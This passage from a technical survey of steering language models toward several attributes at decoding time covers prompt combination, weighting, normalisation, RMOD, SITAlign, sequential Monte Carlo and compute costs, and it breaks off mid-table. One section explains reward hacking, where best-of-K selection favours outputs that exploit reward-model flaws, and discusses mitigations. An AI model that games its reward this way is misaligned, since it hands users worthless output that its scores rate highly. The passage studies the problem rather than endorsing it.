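Attributes can also overlap in meaning. A request for a child's tone implies informality, so combining it with a request for a formal reply weakens the formality. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Palette of Language Models*, try to correct for this when combining one model with several prompts. Leaving out a small additional term, their rule is

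$$\log\pi(y_t)=\frac{\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t)+\sum_i s_i\,c_i\log p_i(y_t)}{M}+\text{constant},\qquad c_i=1+\frac{1}{\sigma(p_i(y_t))}$$

Here $p_i$ is the token's probability with the prompt for attribute $i$, $s_i$ is that attribute's strength, $M$ keeps the total on the base model's scale, and $\sigma$ is the function $1/(1+e^{-z})$. In this rule, $c_i$ is 2.37 for a token that has probability 1 with the attribute's prompt and rises towards 3 for a very unlikely one, whereas an ordinary weighted sum would use the same $c_i$ for every token. If a token clashes with one attribute, its score therefore falls further than it would under an ordinary sum.

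In the derivation, two attributes overlap if their predictions still carry information about each other given the final choice of token. Minimising that shared information leads to $c_i=1+1/p_i$, which is 1,001 for a token with a probability of 0.1%. Such values are unworkable, so Yang and colleagues replaced $p_i$ with $\sigma(p_i)$, which made the rule they tested much milder than the one they derived.

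The test used prompts that conflicted by design. The prompt against toxicity also asked for slightly negative sentiment, while a second prompt asked for a very positive tone. Llama 2 7B continued film reviews at ten ratios of the two prompts' strengths. The average sentiment score was 0.556 with the correction and 0.533 with a plain weighted sum. This is a small gain on an artificial conflict, and the comparison leaves out toxicity, so the more positive text may also have been more toxic.

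### When the reward stops measuring quality

Besides conflicts between attributes, scoring errors cause trouble. A classifier or reward model only approximates what people want, so a strong search for high scores will also find text that the model wrongly scores highly. Researchers call this reward over-optimisation or reward hacking. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) gives the example of reward models that assign higher scores to certain formatting and surface patterns even when these do not improve the reasoning.

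A toy model of best-of-K sampling shows how more search can make text worse. Suppose the reward model correctly scores 99% of responses, whose true quality is spread evenly between 0 and 1. The other 1% use a formatting trick and are worthless, but the reward model scores them 2.

| Responses sampled | Average score from the reward model | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.52 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 1.01 | 0.82 |
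| 100 | 1.63 | 0.36 |

With ten responses, the method usually finds a good one. With 100, there is a 63% chance that at least one uses the trick, and the method selects it, so the score keeps rising with more responses even after quality has begun to fall.

Real systems show the same pattern. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) lists over-optimisation as a known weakness of sampling more responses, and *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) shows that true reward inevitably rises and then falls for a broad class of selection methods. The latter paper proposes hedging, which means tuning the strength of selection to stop near the peak. *From Curiosity to Caution* proposes pessimism, which generally means marking down responses whose scores are uncertain.

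Combining reward models adds more scoring mistakes that generation can exploit. If three reward models each overrate a different 1% of responses, together they overrate about 3%. In the toy model, the best number of samples would then fall from about ten to about five, if the extra reward from a mistake is still large enough after weighting for the overrated response to win. Using a single reward model for several objectives is not a simple fix. Tanwar and Atanasova (2026), in *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, found that models trained jointly on helpfulness and harmlessness often did worse than single-objective ones.

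Steering token by token carries the same risk. A smaller $\beta$ or a larger classifier exponent pushes the text further from the base model's usual output, and often further from the text the reward model was trained on.

### What perplexity leaves out

Perplexity only partly measures the damage to fluency. In the three-attribute test, GeDi had far higher perplexity than contrastive prefixes, yet human raters gave GeDi 3.08 out of 5 for fluency and the prefixes only 2.26. Gu and colleagues concluded that perplexity is relatively unreliable. Their method did best on both measures.

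Perplexity also falls when text becomes less varied. PriorControl has a setting for how widely it samples around an attribute's centre. In a sentiment test, reducing this setting from 1 to 0 lowered perplexity from 85.0 to 34.3. It also lowered distinctness, which measures how many different words and short phrases the texts contain, from 64.9 to 49.9.

This makes it harder to compare single and combined control. PriorControl's perplexity dropped from 54.3 to 34.7 when it had to satisfy three attributes, but this isn't clearly an improvement, because the method samples from a narrower region for combined control and distinctness also fell, from about 62 to 55.5.

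It is also unclear whether Yang and colleagues' correction makes text more fluent or merely safer and more repetitive. In the conflict test, the correction lowered perplexity from 15.5 to 6.6. Unsteered Llama 2 scored about 14 in a related test on film reviews. With two attributes at a strength of 1, the exponents in the corrected rule add up to about 1.2 for unlikely tokens, which makes predictable words more likely, much as a lower temperature would. Human ratings and a measure of variety would help to distinguish fluency from repetition.

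### Editing complete texts

One way to avoid judging unfinished text is to score only complete responses. Energy-based methods give every response a number called its energy:

$$E(x,y)=-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)-\frac{1}{\beta}\sum_i w_i\,r_i(x,y)$$

The ideal steered model samples responses in proportion to $\exp(-E)$, where $E$ is a response's energy. Mix and Match samples from this distribution by repeatedly editing a draft. At each step, it hides one token, proposes a replacement and compares the energies of the two versions. In the simplest form, it always accepts a change that lowers the energy, and accepts one that raises it by 1 with a probability of 37%. After enough edits, this produces samples from the ideal steered model.

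The method needs no look-ahead, because a reply that is both polite and brief gets credit for both. But it can struggle to move between very different replies. Turning a reply that starts with A into one that starts with B may require changing ten words, and the versions in between may make no sense. The sampler rejects most of them, so it can stay stuck for a long time.

*MacLaSa* (Ding, Pang and colleagues, 2023) avoids word-by-word edits by searching a 128-dimensional space. An encoder maps sentences into this space, small classifiers define an energy for each attribute, and an equation solver moves a random point toward low total energy. A decoder then turns the point into text. The method assumes that the attributes are independent, and Ding and colleagues set each attribute's weight by hand.

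These methods did poorly in a more recent comparison, *C3TG* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2025), which tested them on writing stories with several attributes. Accuracy was 24% for COLD (another energy-based method), 32% for MacLaSa and 50% for Mix and Match. Language model arithmetic reached 88%, and a plain prompt 89%. The older methods kept their original designs, so part of the gap may come from weaker language models.

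C3TG first writes a draft by mixing the predictions of models fine-tuned for each attribute, then uses an energy function to guide rewriting. Classifiers score the finished draft, and a language model receives instructions to revise it, for example by increasing humour slightly while keeping the theme of courage. The energy function adds the distance of each attribute from its target to any change in attributes that the current rewrite should leave alone.

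In a test with targets of 0.7 for fear and 1.0 for joy, the average error was 0.08 with C3TG, 0.19 with a prompt and 0.27 with language model arithmetic. Removing C3TG's rewriting stage reduced accuracy on the main story test from 90% to 65%. Classifiers both guide the rewriting and measure the accuracy, which may favour C3TG. Still, by revising a complete draft, the system can repair conflicts that it could not detect at the first token.

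### Keeping several drafts alive

Sequential Monte Carlo keeps the usual left-to-right order but carries many partial responses, called particles, at once. Lew, Tan and colleagues (2023), in *Sequential Monte Carlo Steering of Large Language Models using Probabilistic Programs*, applied it to steering large language models, including finding text that suits two prompts. Each round has three steps:

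1. Extend every particle by a token or a block of tokens.
2. Update each particle's weight, which corrects for the difference between the target distribution and the distribution that proposed the text.
3. When the weights become too uneven, draw a new set of particles in proportion to them. Promising particles get copied and poor ones tend to disappear.

In the earlier example with tokens A and B, about 500 of 1,000 particles start with each token, and separate predictors score the two groups equally. Once the replies are complete, each A particle has a weight of 2.72, while half of the B particles have a weight of 7.39 and half have a weight of 1. The B group then holds 61% of the total weight, as the exact rule requires. The final weights therefore reflect the connection between the attributes, which the early scores missed.

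In the "James" example, the weight would also reflect that the two prompts agreed on almost nothing afterward. Loula and colleagues tested this kind of correction on a model that turns questions into database queries. With grammar rules applied token by token, 55.9% of the queries gave the right answer, and correcting the weights raised this to 59.7%. The correction helped about as much with designing molecules but made no significant difference to inferring an agent's goal from its plan. Adding more informative checks, such as running partial programs, usually helped more.

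Chan and colleagues found that combining two prompts or two models in this way usually beat using the better of the two alone, though not on multiple-choice questions. When they multiplied probabilities, closer approximations to the whole-text distribution generally went with higher accuracy. This suggests that the whole-text product is a useful target as well as a mathematically tidy one.

*Sampling for Quality* (Markovic-Voronov, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) estimates the missing look-ahead directly by having the model write several continuations of a partial response and averaging their scores. For two attributes, the same approach would score every continuation on both, so the average would include the covariance that separate predictors omit. To save computation, the method uses these estimates only to decide whether to replace weak duplicate particles. With a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model,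 it solved 87.8% of the programming problems in HumanEval and 78.4% of the maths problems in MATH500, outperforming a reinforcement learning method on both.

Those tests reward correct answers and do not involve competing attributes. The grammar experiments for language learners are closer to this problem. In those experiments, sequential Monte Carlo outperformed FUDGE, perhaps partly because of better attribute tests.

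The method still depends on some of its particles being good drafts. If early scores strongly favour A, the method may discard every B particle before any reply is complete. In the basic version, which doesn't resample, the number of samples needed grows exponentially with the KL divergence between the target and the proposals. A divergence of 5 requires roughly 150 samples, and a divergence of 20 requires hundreds of millions.

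Adding particles has one advantage over drawing more samples in best-of-K. Raising $K$ favors whatever the reward model scores highest, including text it overrates. Adding particles brings the output closer to a fixed target, in which $\beta$ limits the influence of any score. A flawed reward still distorts that target, but using more particles does not by itself make the distortion worse.

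## Setting the weights and getting the intended trade-off

Better sampling brings text closer to the target distribution, but that target may not match what the user intended. Someone who gives helpfulness and brevity equal weights probably expects them to matter equally, though their actual influence also depends on the scores the reward models produce.

### Scale, spread and overlap

Suppose someone asks how long to boil an egg, and the controller has three replies to choose from.

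| Reply | Helpfulness | Brevity | Total, equal weights | Total, helpfulness × 10 | Total after normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full explanation | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.55 | 4.60 | −0.10 |
| Time and one tip | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.65 | 3.80 | 0.19 |
| Time only | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.60 | 1.95 | −0.09 |

At equal weights, the reply with one tip wins. Multiplying every helpfulness score by ten doesn't change which replies are more helpful, but it makes the full explanation win. To undo this, the user would need weights of 1/11 for helpfulness and 10/11 for brevity. Adding a constant to every helpfulness score would change nothing, because all three totals would rise by the same amount.

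Two rewards on the same scale can still differ in influence. If candidates score between 0.90 and 0.92 on harmlessness but between 0.2 and 0.8 on helpfulness, helpfulness determines nearly every choice. Karmakar and colleagues prove that a reward's influence on the ranking is proportional to its weight times its standard deviation across the candidates.

When rewards measure similar things, those things also count more than once in the total. For example, if three rewards have equal spread and equal weights, and two have a correlation of 0.9 with each other but are unrelated to the third, the total has a correlation of 0.87 with each of those two and 0.46 with the third. This kind of overlap may explain a result in *Robust Multi-Objective Controlled Decoding of Large Language Models*, which used five rewards on a common scale. Instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness tended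 to rise together, and equal weights improved them at the expense of the fifth reward, safety.

### Normalising the scores: Swiss-Knife

Swiss-Knife deals with scale and spread by comparing each candidate only with the others in its batch. At each step, a small model proposes seven continuations, and a separate scorer for each objective rates all seven. Candidate-batch normalisation then rescales the ratings:

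$$\hat\mu_i^{(k)}=\frac{\mu_i^{(k)}-\text{mean}(\mu^{(k)})}{\text{std}(\mu^{(k)})}$$

Here $\mu_i^{(k)}$ is candidate $i$'s score on objective $k$, and the mean and standard deviation are computed over the current batch. The last column of the egg table uses this formula, so multiplying helpfulness by ten does not change its totals.

When all the candidates are harmless, normalisation can give meaningless differences in harmlessness as much influence as serious ones. For example, harmlessness scores of 0.991, 0.992 and 0.993 become −1.22, 0 and 1.22, exactly as scores of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 would.

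After normalising, Swiss-Knife adds up each candidate's weighted scores and compares the candidates in pairs. Leaving out a term for fluency, the probability that candidate $i$ beats candidate $j$ is

$$P(i\succ j)=\Phi\left(\frac{\mu_i-\mu_j}{\sqrt{\sigma_i^2+\sigma_j^2}}\right)$$

where $\mu_i$ is now the weighted total, $\sigma_i$ is its estimated uncertainty and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. A lead of 0.5 gives a 76% chance of winning if both uncertainties are 0.5, but only 57% if both are 2. The candidates play five rounds of a tournament with Elo ratings, the system used in chess. The program then draws one at random, favouring those with high ratings and high weighted scores.

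The tournament is meant to limit the damage from scoring errors. If a program always picks the highest-scoring candidate, a tiny error can change its pick when two candidates are nearly tied. In a random draw, the same error only slightly changes the odds. But a random draw based on ordinary scores would also have this advantage. Shuffling the uncertainty estimates among the candidates barely changed the results, so the estimates didn't identify unreliable scores.

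Karmakar and colleagues compared six methods on 120 prompts, using seven weightings of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. A separate language model, Qwen2.5-32B, graded the replies. The harmonic mean in the table is low if any one of the three grades is low.

| Method | Quality | Safety | Honesty | Harmonic mean | Hypervolume |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swiss-Knife | 0.800 | 0.964 | 0.677 | 0.797 | 0.580 |
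| Unsteered model | 0.696 | 0.975 | 0.651 | 0.750 | 0.495 |
| Best-of-7 | 0.674 | 0.977 | 0.651 | 0.742 | 0.471 |
| Parameter merging | 0.650 | 0.964 | 0.602 | 0.708 | 0.506 |
| ARGS | 0.607 | 0.972 | 0.586 | 0.685 | 0.396 |
| Multi-objective decoding | 0.348 | 0.991 | 0.410 | 0.474 | 0.163 |

Swiss-Knife gave the best replies overall, but the weights hardly affected them. Its harmonic mean varied by 0.028 across the seven settings, about as much as for the unsteered model, which ignores the weights. With all the weight on honesty, it scored 0.649 for honesty, less than the 0.694 it reached at two mixed settings. The rank correlation between an objective's weight and its grade was 0.21, which is not statistically significant with so few settings.

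Removing normalisation made the results much worse. On half the prompts, the harmonic mean fell from 0.741 to 0.524 and honesty fell by 0.246, while safety barely changed. The typical standard deviations before normalisation were 0.0050 for harmlessness, 0.0035 for helpfulness and 0.0008 for honesty. Karmakar and colleagues calculate that, at equal weights, these differences give honesty 9% of the influence instead of a third. The test doesn't isolate this effect, however, because it also removed the scaling that balances the tournament ratings against the weighted scores.

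### Trade-offs that weighted sums can miss

Even when the rewards are scaled well, there may be no setting of the weights that produces the trade-off a user wants. *GraphAllocBench* (2026), a benchmark for learning policies with several objectives, repeats a common warning that weighted sums work poorly when the Pareto frontier is not convex. Whether this applies to steering depends on how the program chooses its text.

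If three replies have helpfulness and harmlessness rewards of (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.45, 0.45), then weights of $w$ on helpfulness and $1-w$ on harmlessness give them totals of $w$, $1-w$ and 0.45. One of the first two totals is always at least 0.5, so no weighting selects the balanced reply, even though neither of the others beats it on both rewards. Maximising the lower of the two rewards would select it, because its lower reward is 0.45 and the others' is 0.

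Tossing a coin between the two extreme replies gives average rewards of (0.5, 0.5), which is better than the balanced reply on both rewards. Changing the odds of choosing each of two policies can give any average on the straight line between theirs, so the set of attainable averages is convex. Every point on the frontier of a convex set is optimal for some weighting. *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* (Qiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) notes that weighted sums can therefore find all the Pareto-optimal policies if policies may be random, and gives an example where this fails for deterministic ones. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014) describes a similar failure, in which no weighting selects one of several mining locations because it has too few minerals.

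Weights may still be a poor way of choosing among random policies. In the example, any weight on helpfulness above 0.5 always selects the first reply, and any weight below 0.5 always selects the second. At exactly 0.5, all mixtures of the two tie. *Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes* (2026) shows that, with $K$ objectives, a mixture of at most $K$ deterministic policies is optimal for any preference that always favours improvement, even if that preference doesn't follow a weighted sum.

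*SURF* (Jiang, Huang and Chen, 2026) shows that when each objective includes a KL penalty, every weighting has a single best policy and every Pareto-optimal point is best for some weighting. The common warning that a weighted sum can miss some Pareto-optimal points therefore doesn't apply to the ideal steered model.

It does apply to methods that choose the candidate with the highest total from a fixed set, such as best-of-K and blockwise decoding. Normalisation doesn't help, because it changes the weights needed to select a given candidate but doesn't change which candidates can be selected. A good average also may not satisfy someone who receives only one reply. With the coin toss, half of the users get a reply that scores zero for helpfulness, and the other half get one that scores zero for harmlessness.

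Qiu and colleagues favour an alternative called Tchebycheff scalarisation. It measures how far each reward falls short of its best achievable value, multiplies each shortfall by the reward's weight, and minimises the largest weighted shortfall. In the three-reply example, the best value of each reward is 1. At equal weights, the largest weighted shortfall is 0.5 for each extreme reply and 0.275 for the balanced one, so the method picks the balanced reply. With a weight of 0.75 on helpfulness and 0.25 on the other reward, it picks the most helpful reply. The method requires an estimate of the best achievable rewards, and *GraphAllocBench* notes that these are not readily available during learning.

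### Even steps in the weights, uneven steps in the results

Even when every trade-off is reachable, small changes in the weights can have very uneven effects. Suppose the base model is equally likely to give either of two replies, with rewards of (1, 0) and (0, 1), and $\beta$ is 0.1. As the weight on the first reward increases from 0 to 0.3, the probability of the first reply rises only from almost zero to 1.8%. Between weights of 0.4 and 0.6, it jumps from 12% to 88%. In a standard sweep from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, eight of the eleven weights put this probability within two percentage points of 0% or 100%.

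For the ideal steered model, moving weight from reward 2 to reward 1 changes the gap between their averages at this rate:

$$\frac{d}{dw}\,\mathbb{E}[r_1-r_2]=\frac{1}{\beta}\,\text{Var}(r_1-r_2)$$

The change is fastest while the model is still likely to produce replies with very different trade-offs, and it slows once one kind of reply dominates.

Jiang and colleagues correct for this by choosing weights that produce evenly spaced results. Their method, SURF, starts with a set of weights, finds the best policy for each and measures the distances between neighbouring results. It then moves the weights closer together where the results are far apart, and repeats. In the two-reply example, probabilities of 25%, 50% and 75% require weights of about 0.445, 0.5 and 0.555. The two rewards in this example already have the same scale and spread, so normalisation alone would not have produced even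 coverage.

### Protecting the lowest objective: RMOD

Robust multi-objective decoding (RMOD) removes the need for the user to set weights. It looks for the policy that does best under the least favourable weights:

$$\max_{\pi}\,\min_{w}\;\;\lambda\sum_i w_i\,V_i(\pi)-\text{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

$V_i(\pi)$ is the expected value of objective $i$ if $\pi$ chooses the next block of text, and the weights add up to 1. The least favourable weights fall on whichever objective has the lowest value, so the policy has to improve that objective. For any fixed weights, the best policy has the usual exponential form. Substituting it leaves a convex problem with only one unknown per objective:

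$$w^*=\arg\min_{w}\;\log\,\mathbb{E}_{z\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\Big[\exp\Big(\lambda\sum_i w_i\,V_i(z)\Big)\Big]$$

RMOD samples and scores blocks as in blockwise controlled decoding, but it calculates new weights each time it chooses a block. It starts with equal weights and adjusts them repeatedly, making the largest reductions for objectives with high values. It then keeps the candidate block with the highest weighted value. The main test used 16 candidates of 16 tokens each.

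In the exact solution, all objectives with a positive weight have the same expected value, and any objective with zero weight has a value at least as high. The weights can change within a reply. In one example, they favoured truthfulness in the first two blocks and shifted toward safety in the next two.

In the experiments, a small $\lambda$ kept the weights nearly equal, and a large $\lambda$ concentrated them on the lowest objective. The weights probably stayed nearly equal at small $\lambda$ because they were adjusted only a limited number of times. In the exact problem, a very small $\lambda$ puts all the weight on the lowest objective, because such weak steering cannot raise it above the others.

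Keeping the block with the highest weighted value also conflicts with the goal of protecting the lowest objective. If the three sampled blocks had values of (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.45, 0.45), the least favourable weights would be equal, and the program would choose one of the first two blocks, leaving one objective at 0. The exact policy would avoid this on average by choosing at random.

The main test used Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, with 1,024 prompts from Anthropic's dialogue data. The average reward on the worse of the two objectives, helpfulness and harmlessness, was 1.27 with RMOD and 1.12 with equal weights. However, the test used the same reward models to train the value functions and to grade the replies.

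As a more independent check, GPT-4o scored each reply separately for helpfulness and harmlessness. A steered reply won if the lower of its two scores was higher than the unsteered reply's lower score. RMOD won on 59.1% of prompts and equal weights on 57.6%, a difference of about 15 prompts. Choosing the most helpful of 16 complete replies won on 58.5%. RMOD's advantage on this measure is too small to be convincing.

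With up to ten objectives, including autonomy, justice and compassion, RMOD also did better than equal weights on the lowest reward. Both methods did worse as the number of objectives grew.

The method assumes that the lowest-scoring objective always deserves priority, however much the others lose. It also requires scores on different objectives to be directly comparable. Subtracting 5 from every helpfulness score would not change which reply a weighted sum chooses, but under this method it could make helpfulness the lowest-scoring objective in every reply. Choosing the zero point of each reward is therefore a value judgement, even though the user never sets a weight.

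### Setting minimum levels: SITAlign

Some users want as much helpfulness as possible, provided that harmlessness stays above an acceptable level. *Bounded Rationality for LLMs* (2025) introduces SITAlign for this purpose. The name refers to satisficing, Herbert Simon's term for settling for what is good enough. SITAlign maximises one reward subject to a minimum for each of the others:

$$\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[Q_1]-\beta\,\text{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})\quad\text{subject to}\quad\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[Q_i]\ge b_i\;\;\text{for } i\ge 2$$

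$Q_i$ is the expected final reward on objective $i$ after a given token, and $b_i$ is the minimum. The solution again has the form of a weighted sum:

$$\pi^*(z)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(z)\,\exp\Big(\frac{1}{\beta}\Big[Q_1(z)+\sum_{i\ge2}\lambda_i\,Q_i(z)\Big]\Big)$$

Here the minimums determine the weights $\lambda_i$, called Lagrange multipliers. A multiplier is zero when the text would meet the corresponding minimum without it, and rises as that minimum becomes harder to meet.

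Suppose the base model is equally likely to choose either of two tokens, and $\beta$ is 1. The first token leads to a helpfulness of 1 and a harmlessness of −16, and the second leads to 0 and −8. With no minimum on average harmlessness, steering for helpfulness chooses the first token 73% of the time, for an average harmlessness of −13.8. A minimum of −14 changes nothing, because the average already meets it. A minimum of −12 requires a multiplier of 0.125 on the harmlessness reward, which brings the first token's probability back to 50%.

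At each position, SITAlign takes ten candidate tokens and has a model finish the response after each one. It scores the finished responses to estimate every $Q_i$. Solving for the multipliers exactly would take too long, so SITAlign uses a quadratic approximation with a direct solution, then reweights the candidates and chooses the next token.

To find a suitable minimum, the researchers had GPT-4 judge replies with harmlessness rewards between −36 and 0. It judged more than 90% of those scoring at least −12 harmless. GPT-4 also compared each method's replies to safety prompts with baseline replies. SITAlign with a minimum of −12 beat multi-objective decoding by 22.3% on the share of replies rated at least as helpful as the baseline. When helpfulness was the main goal and humour had a minimum, SITAlign's advantage was about 10%.

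Multi-objective decoding scored higher on the rewards for which SITAlign only had to meet a minimum, so the results may show two points on a similar frontier rather than a better frontier for SITAlign. Comparing SITAlign with several weightings of multi-objective decoding would help settle this. GPT-4 also helped set the harmlessness minimum and graded the replies, so any systematic errors in its judgments would affect both the minimum and the grades.

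Raising the minimum required harmlessness lowered helpfulness, while the gains in harmlessness levelled off. This supports stopping once harmlessness is good enough, at least as judged by GPT-4.

SITAlign assumes that no amount of helpfulness can make up for missing a minimum, and that exceeding it has no value. But the minimum applies to the average over possible continuations, not to each reply. In the two-token example, the average of −12 meets the minimum even though half the replies score −16. A user who wants every reply to be safe needs a separate check on the finished text.

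### Objectives as competing payers: the common-agency game

*Common-agency Games for Multi-Objective Test-Time Alignment* borrows from an economic model in which several parties, called principals, pay one agent to act in their interests. The language model is the agent, and each objective is a principal that offers payments for particular tokens. If $Y(z)$ is the total payment for token $z$, the language model's response is

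$$\pi(z)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(z)\,\exp\big(Y(z)/\tau\big)$$

where $\tau$ has the same role as $\beta$. An objective's payoff is the average of its weighted reward minus its payment:

$$u_j=\sum_z\pi(z)\,\big[w_j\,q_j(z)-y_j(z)\big],\qquad 0\le y_j(z)\le w_j\,q_j(z)$$

Here $q_j$ is the token's reward on objective $j$, and $y_j$ is that objective's payment. At each position, the program considers the 50 most probable tokens. It calculates each objective's best payments while holding the others' fixed, and repeats this until the payments stop changing. The total payments must also be large enough to justify the language model's departure from the base probabilities.

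Suppose a base model is equally likely to say "Yes" or "No", and $\tau$ is 0.1. The helpfulness reward is 1 for "Yes" and 0 for "No", and the harmlessness reward is the reverse. With weights of 0.75 on helpfulness and 0.25 on harmlessness, a weighted sum chooses "Yes" 99% of the time. In the game, the helpfulness player offers a reward of 0.26 for "Yes" and the harmlessness player offers 0.12 for "No", so "Yes" has a probability of 80%. The lower-weighted player has more influence in the game than in the weighted sum because the other player gains little from raising its offer when the model already chooses its preferred answer most of the time.

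The paper includes a theorem that the equilibrium maximises the weighted reward minus penalties for KL divergence and for making any token much less likely. But in this example, that formula gives "Yes" a probability of 56% instead of 80%. The proof treats one term as constant, although it changes with the token probabilities.

In the Alpaca-7B safety test described earlier, the game reached a hypervolume of 261.3, more than twice that of multi-objective decoding, GenARM or PARM. Its mean inner product was 0.795, compared with 0.513 for multi-objective decoding. Part of this advantage may come from stronger steering, because the GenARM baseline multiplied its reward models' log-probabilities by weights of at most 1, while a $\tau$ of 0.1 let the game amplify its rewards up to tenfold. The paper also reports using the same two public reward models for the initial rewards and the final grades,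 although its appendix describes steering with GenARM's reward models.

The advantage was much smaller with three objectives. Across 31 weight settings, the game's hypervolume was 7.26, compared with 7.17 for GenARM. The game did better than GenARM when balancing helpfulness and humour (2.26 vs. 1.60) but worse when balancing harmlessness and humour (1.53 vs. 1.81).

The result of this approach depends on how someone divides the objectives. Splitting the example's helpfulness objective into two identical ones, each with a weight of 0.375, lowers the probability of "Yes" from 80% to 66%. Each benefits from the other's payments, so together they pay less than the single objective did. Whoever lists the objectives can therefore shift the balance without changing any reward or the total weight on helpfulness. A weighted sum would give the same result before and after the split.

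### Measuring control

Researchers often summarise a sweep over the weights with hypervolume and the mean inner product, as Lin and colleagues did for PARM. Neither metric directly measures whether the weights have the intended effect.

A method can score higher than another on both hypervolume and mean inner product even if it ignores its weights. For example, one method might always get rewards of (2, 2), while another gets (2.2, 0.5), (1.5, 1.5) and (0.5, 2.2) as the weight moves from the first reward to the second. With a reference point of (0, 0), the first method has a hypervolume of 4 and the second has 2.95. Their mean inner products are 2 and 1.97. Many users might prefer the first method's text, but they couldn't use the weights to control the trade-off. Swiss-Knife is close to this case, with the highest hypervolume of the six methods and almost no response to its weights.

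Measures of spacing can be misleading in a similar way. Swiss-Knife's results were the most evenly spaced of the six, but Karmakar and colleagues acknowledge that the results covered only a narrow range. Reporting the lowest and highest value of each reward alongside the spacing would show how wide the range is.

A more direct test is whether the balance moves in the requested direction. Under the ideal formula, shifting weight from one reward to another never lowers the second reward's average relative to the first's. If a sweep of the weights shows such a drop, by more than chance would explain, the controller isn't following the weights. The test doesn't show whether "three times as important" means the same thing to the user as it does in the formula. To find that out, researchers would have to ask people to choose their weights and then judge the resulting text.

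## What each method costs in computing time and memory

A user can change the reward weights of a steered model without retraining it, but each steered reply takes more computation than an unsteered one. The amount of extra computation depends mainly on the controller's size and how often it runs.

### Passes per token

An unsteered model makes one forward pass for each new token. The table shows the work per token for each method.

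| Method | Work for each token | Cost of another attribute |
|---|---|---|
| PPLM | A forward and a backward pass of the base model for each of 3 to 10 updates, then a final forward pass | No further passes of the base model |
| GeDi | One base-model pass and two passes of a small model | Two more small-model passes |
| FUDGE | One base-model pass and a classifier call for each of 200 candidates | 200 more classifier calls |
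| Blockwise decoding | K base-model passes, plus a scorer that reads all K continuations | Another scorer |
| Multi-objective decoding | One pass of each policy | Another full-sized policy |
| GenARM | One base-model pass and one reward-model pass per attribute | Another reward-model pass |
| PARM and UniARM | One base-model pass and one reward-model pass | No further passes |

*GeDi* gives timings for GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters, on passages of 256 tokens. Unsteered generation took 0.060 seconds per token, GeDi took 0.095 and PPLM took 3.116. A full passage therefore takes about 15 seconds unsteered, 24 seconds with GeDi and 13 minutes with PPLM. The hardware is old, so the ratios are more useful than the times. GeDi took 1.6 times as long as the base model, and PPLM took 52 times as long. PPLM's ten updates require 21 passes, so counting passes underestimates its running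 time.

### Parameter counts as a rough guide

Generating a token uses nearly every parameter of a model once, so the number of parameters is a reasonable proxy for cost. If each controller $j$ makes one pass per token and has $N_j$ parameters, then

$$\text{relative cost}\approx\frac{N_{\text{base}}+\sum_j N_j}{N_{\text{base}}}$$

A 65-billion-parameter base model with two 7-billion-parameter reward models uses about 1.22 times as many parameters as the base model alone (79/65). With one reward model, the ratio is 1.11. Two policies of equal size use twice as many parameters as one. With five objectives, the estimated ratios are 1.54 for GenARM, 1.11 for PARM and 5 for multi-objective decoding.

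The three-objective assistant tests described earlier show how well the proxy works. Lin and colleagues timed the generation of 512 tokens with the 7-billion-parameter base model, and *UniARM* reports times for 128 tokens with the 13-billion-parameter base model.

| Test | GenARM | PARM | Measured ratio | Ratio from parameter counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1B guiding 7B | 48.39 s | 38.96 s | 1.24 | 1.27 |
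| 7B guiding 13B | 18.61 s | 8.69 s | 2.14 | 1.70 |

UniARM took the same time as PARM in the larger test. Lin and colleagues describe PARM as $k$ times faster than GenARM with $k$ objectives, but that speedup applies only to the time spent running the reward models. When the reward models are small, the base model takes most of the time, so running one reward model instead of three reduces the total by only about a fifth.

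Lin and colleagues also count the models that each method has to train and load for $k$ objectives.

| Method | Trained beforehand | Loaded during generation |
|---|---|---|
| Parameter merging | k base models | 1 merged model |
| Multi-objective decoding | k base models | k base models |
| Multi-objective decoding with small models | k small models | 1 base model and k small models |
| GenARM | k reward models | 1 base model and k reward models |
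| PARM | 1 reward model | 1 base model and 1 reward model |

The small-model version of multi-objective decoding took 58.98 seconds in the 512-token test, longer than GenARM. Shi and colleagues' formula for this version also uses the untuned small model, which may explain the difference.

At two bytes per parameter, a 65-billion-parameter model needs 130 GB of memory for its weights, and a 7-billion-parameter reward model needs 14 GB. Reward models that are adapters on the same network can share one copy of its weights. In the 512-token test, GenARM's three adapters had only 4.6 million trainable parameters in total, and PARM's had 1.5 million. Sharing saves memory, but GenARM still has to run the network once for each adapter.

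### Cheaper scoring

Token-level methods save the most computation by scoring every possible next token in one call, as FaRMA does. Rashid and colleagues counted about 600 reward-model calls per summary with ARGS or controlled decoding, which scored ten candidates per token, and 53 with FaRMA. FaRMA still took 3 seconds per summary, compared with 1.2 for the unsteered model. In a dialogue test, halving the size of FaRMA's reward model cut the time for 50 replies from 5 minutes to 3, but also lowered the average reward from 1.80 to 1.41. The unsteered model scored 1.18.

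Methods that score candidates one by one can avoid reprocessing the earlier text for each candidate. *Reward-Augmented Decoding* (2023) uses a reward model that processes text only from left to right, so it can reuse its computation for earlier tokens and process only the new token for each candidate. A classifier that processes text in both directions, such as BERT, has to process the whole passage again for each candidate.

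A controller can also reuse the base model's own computation. In *SyRuP*, Kim, Kang and Kim (2026) trained a small reward head that reads the base model's hidden states and scores how well each candidate token follows the system prompt, the developer's standing instructions to the model. They also tested a contrastive signal, which compares the base model's predictions with and without those instructions. The table gives results for a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters. GPT-4o mini graded the replies from 1 to 5.

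| Method | Relative time per token | Peak memory | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 1.00 | 2.9 GB | 3.25 |
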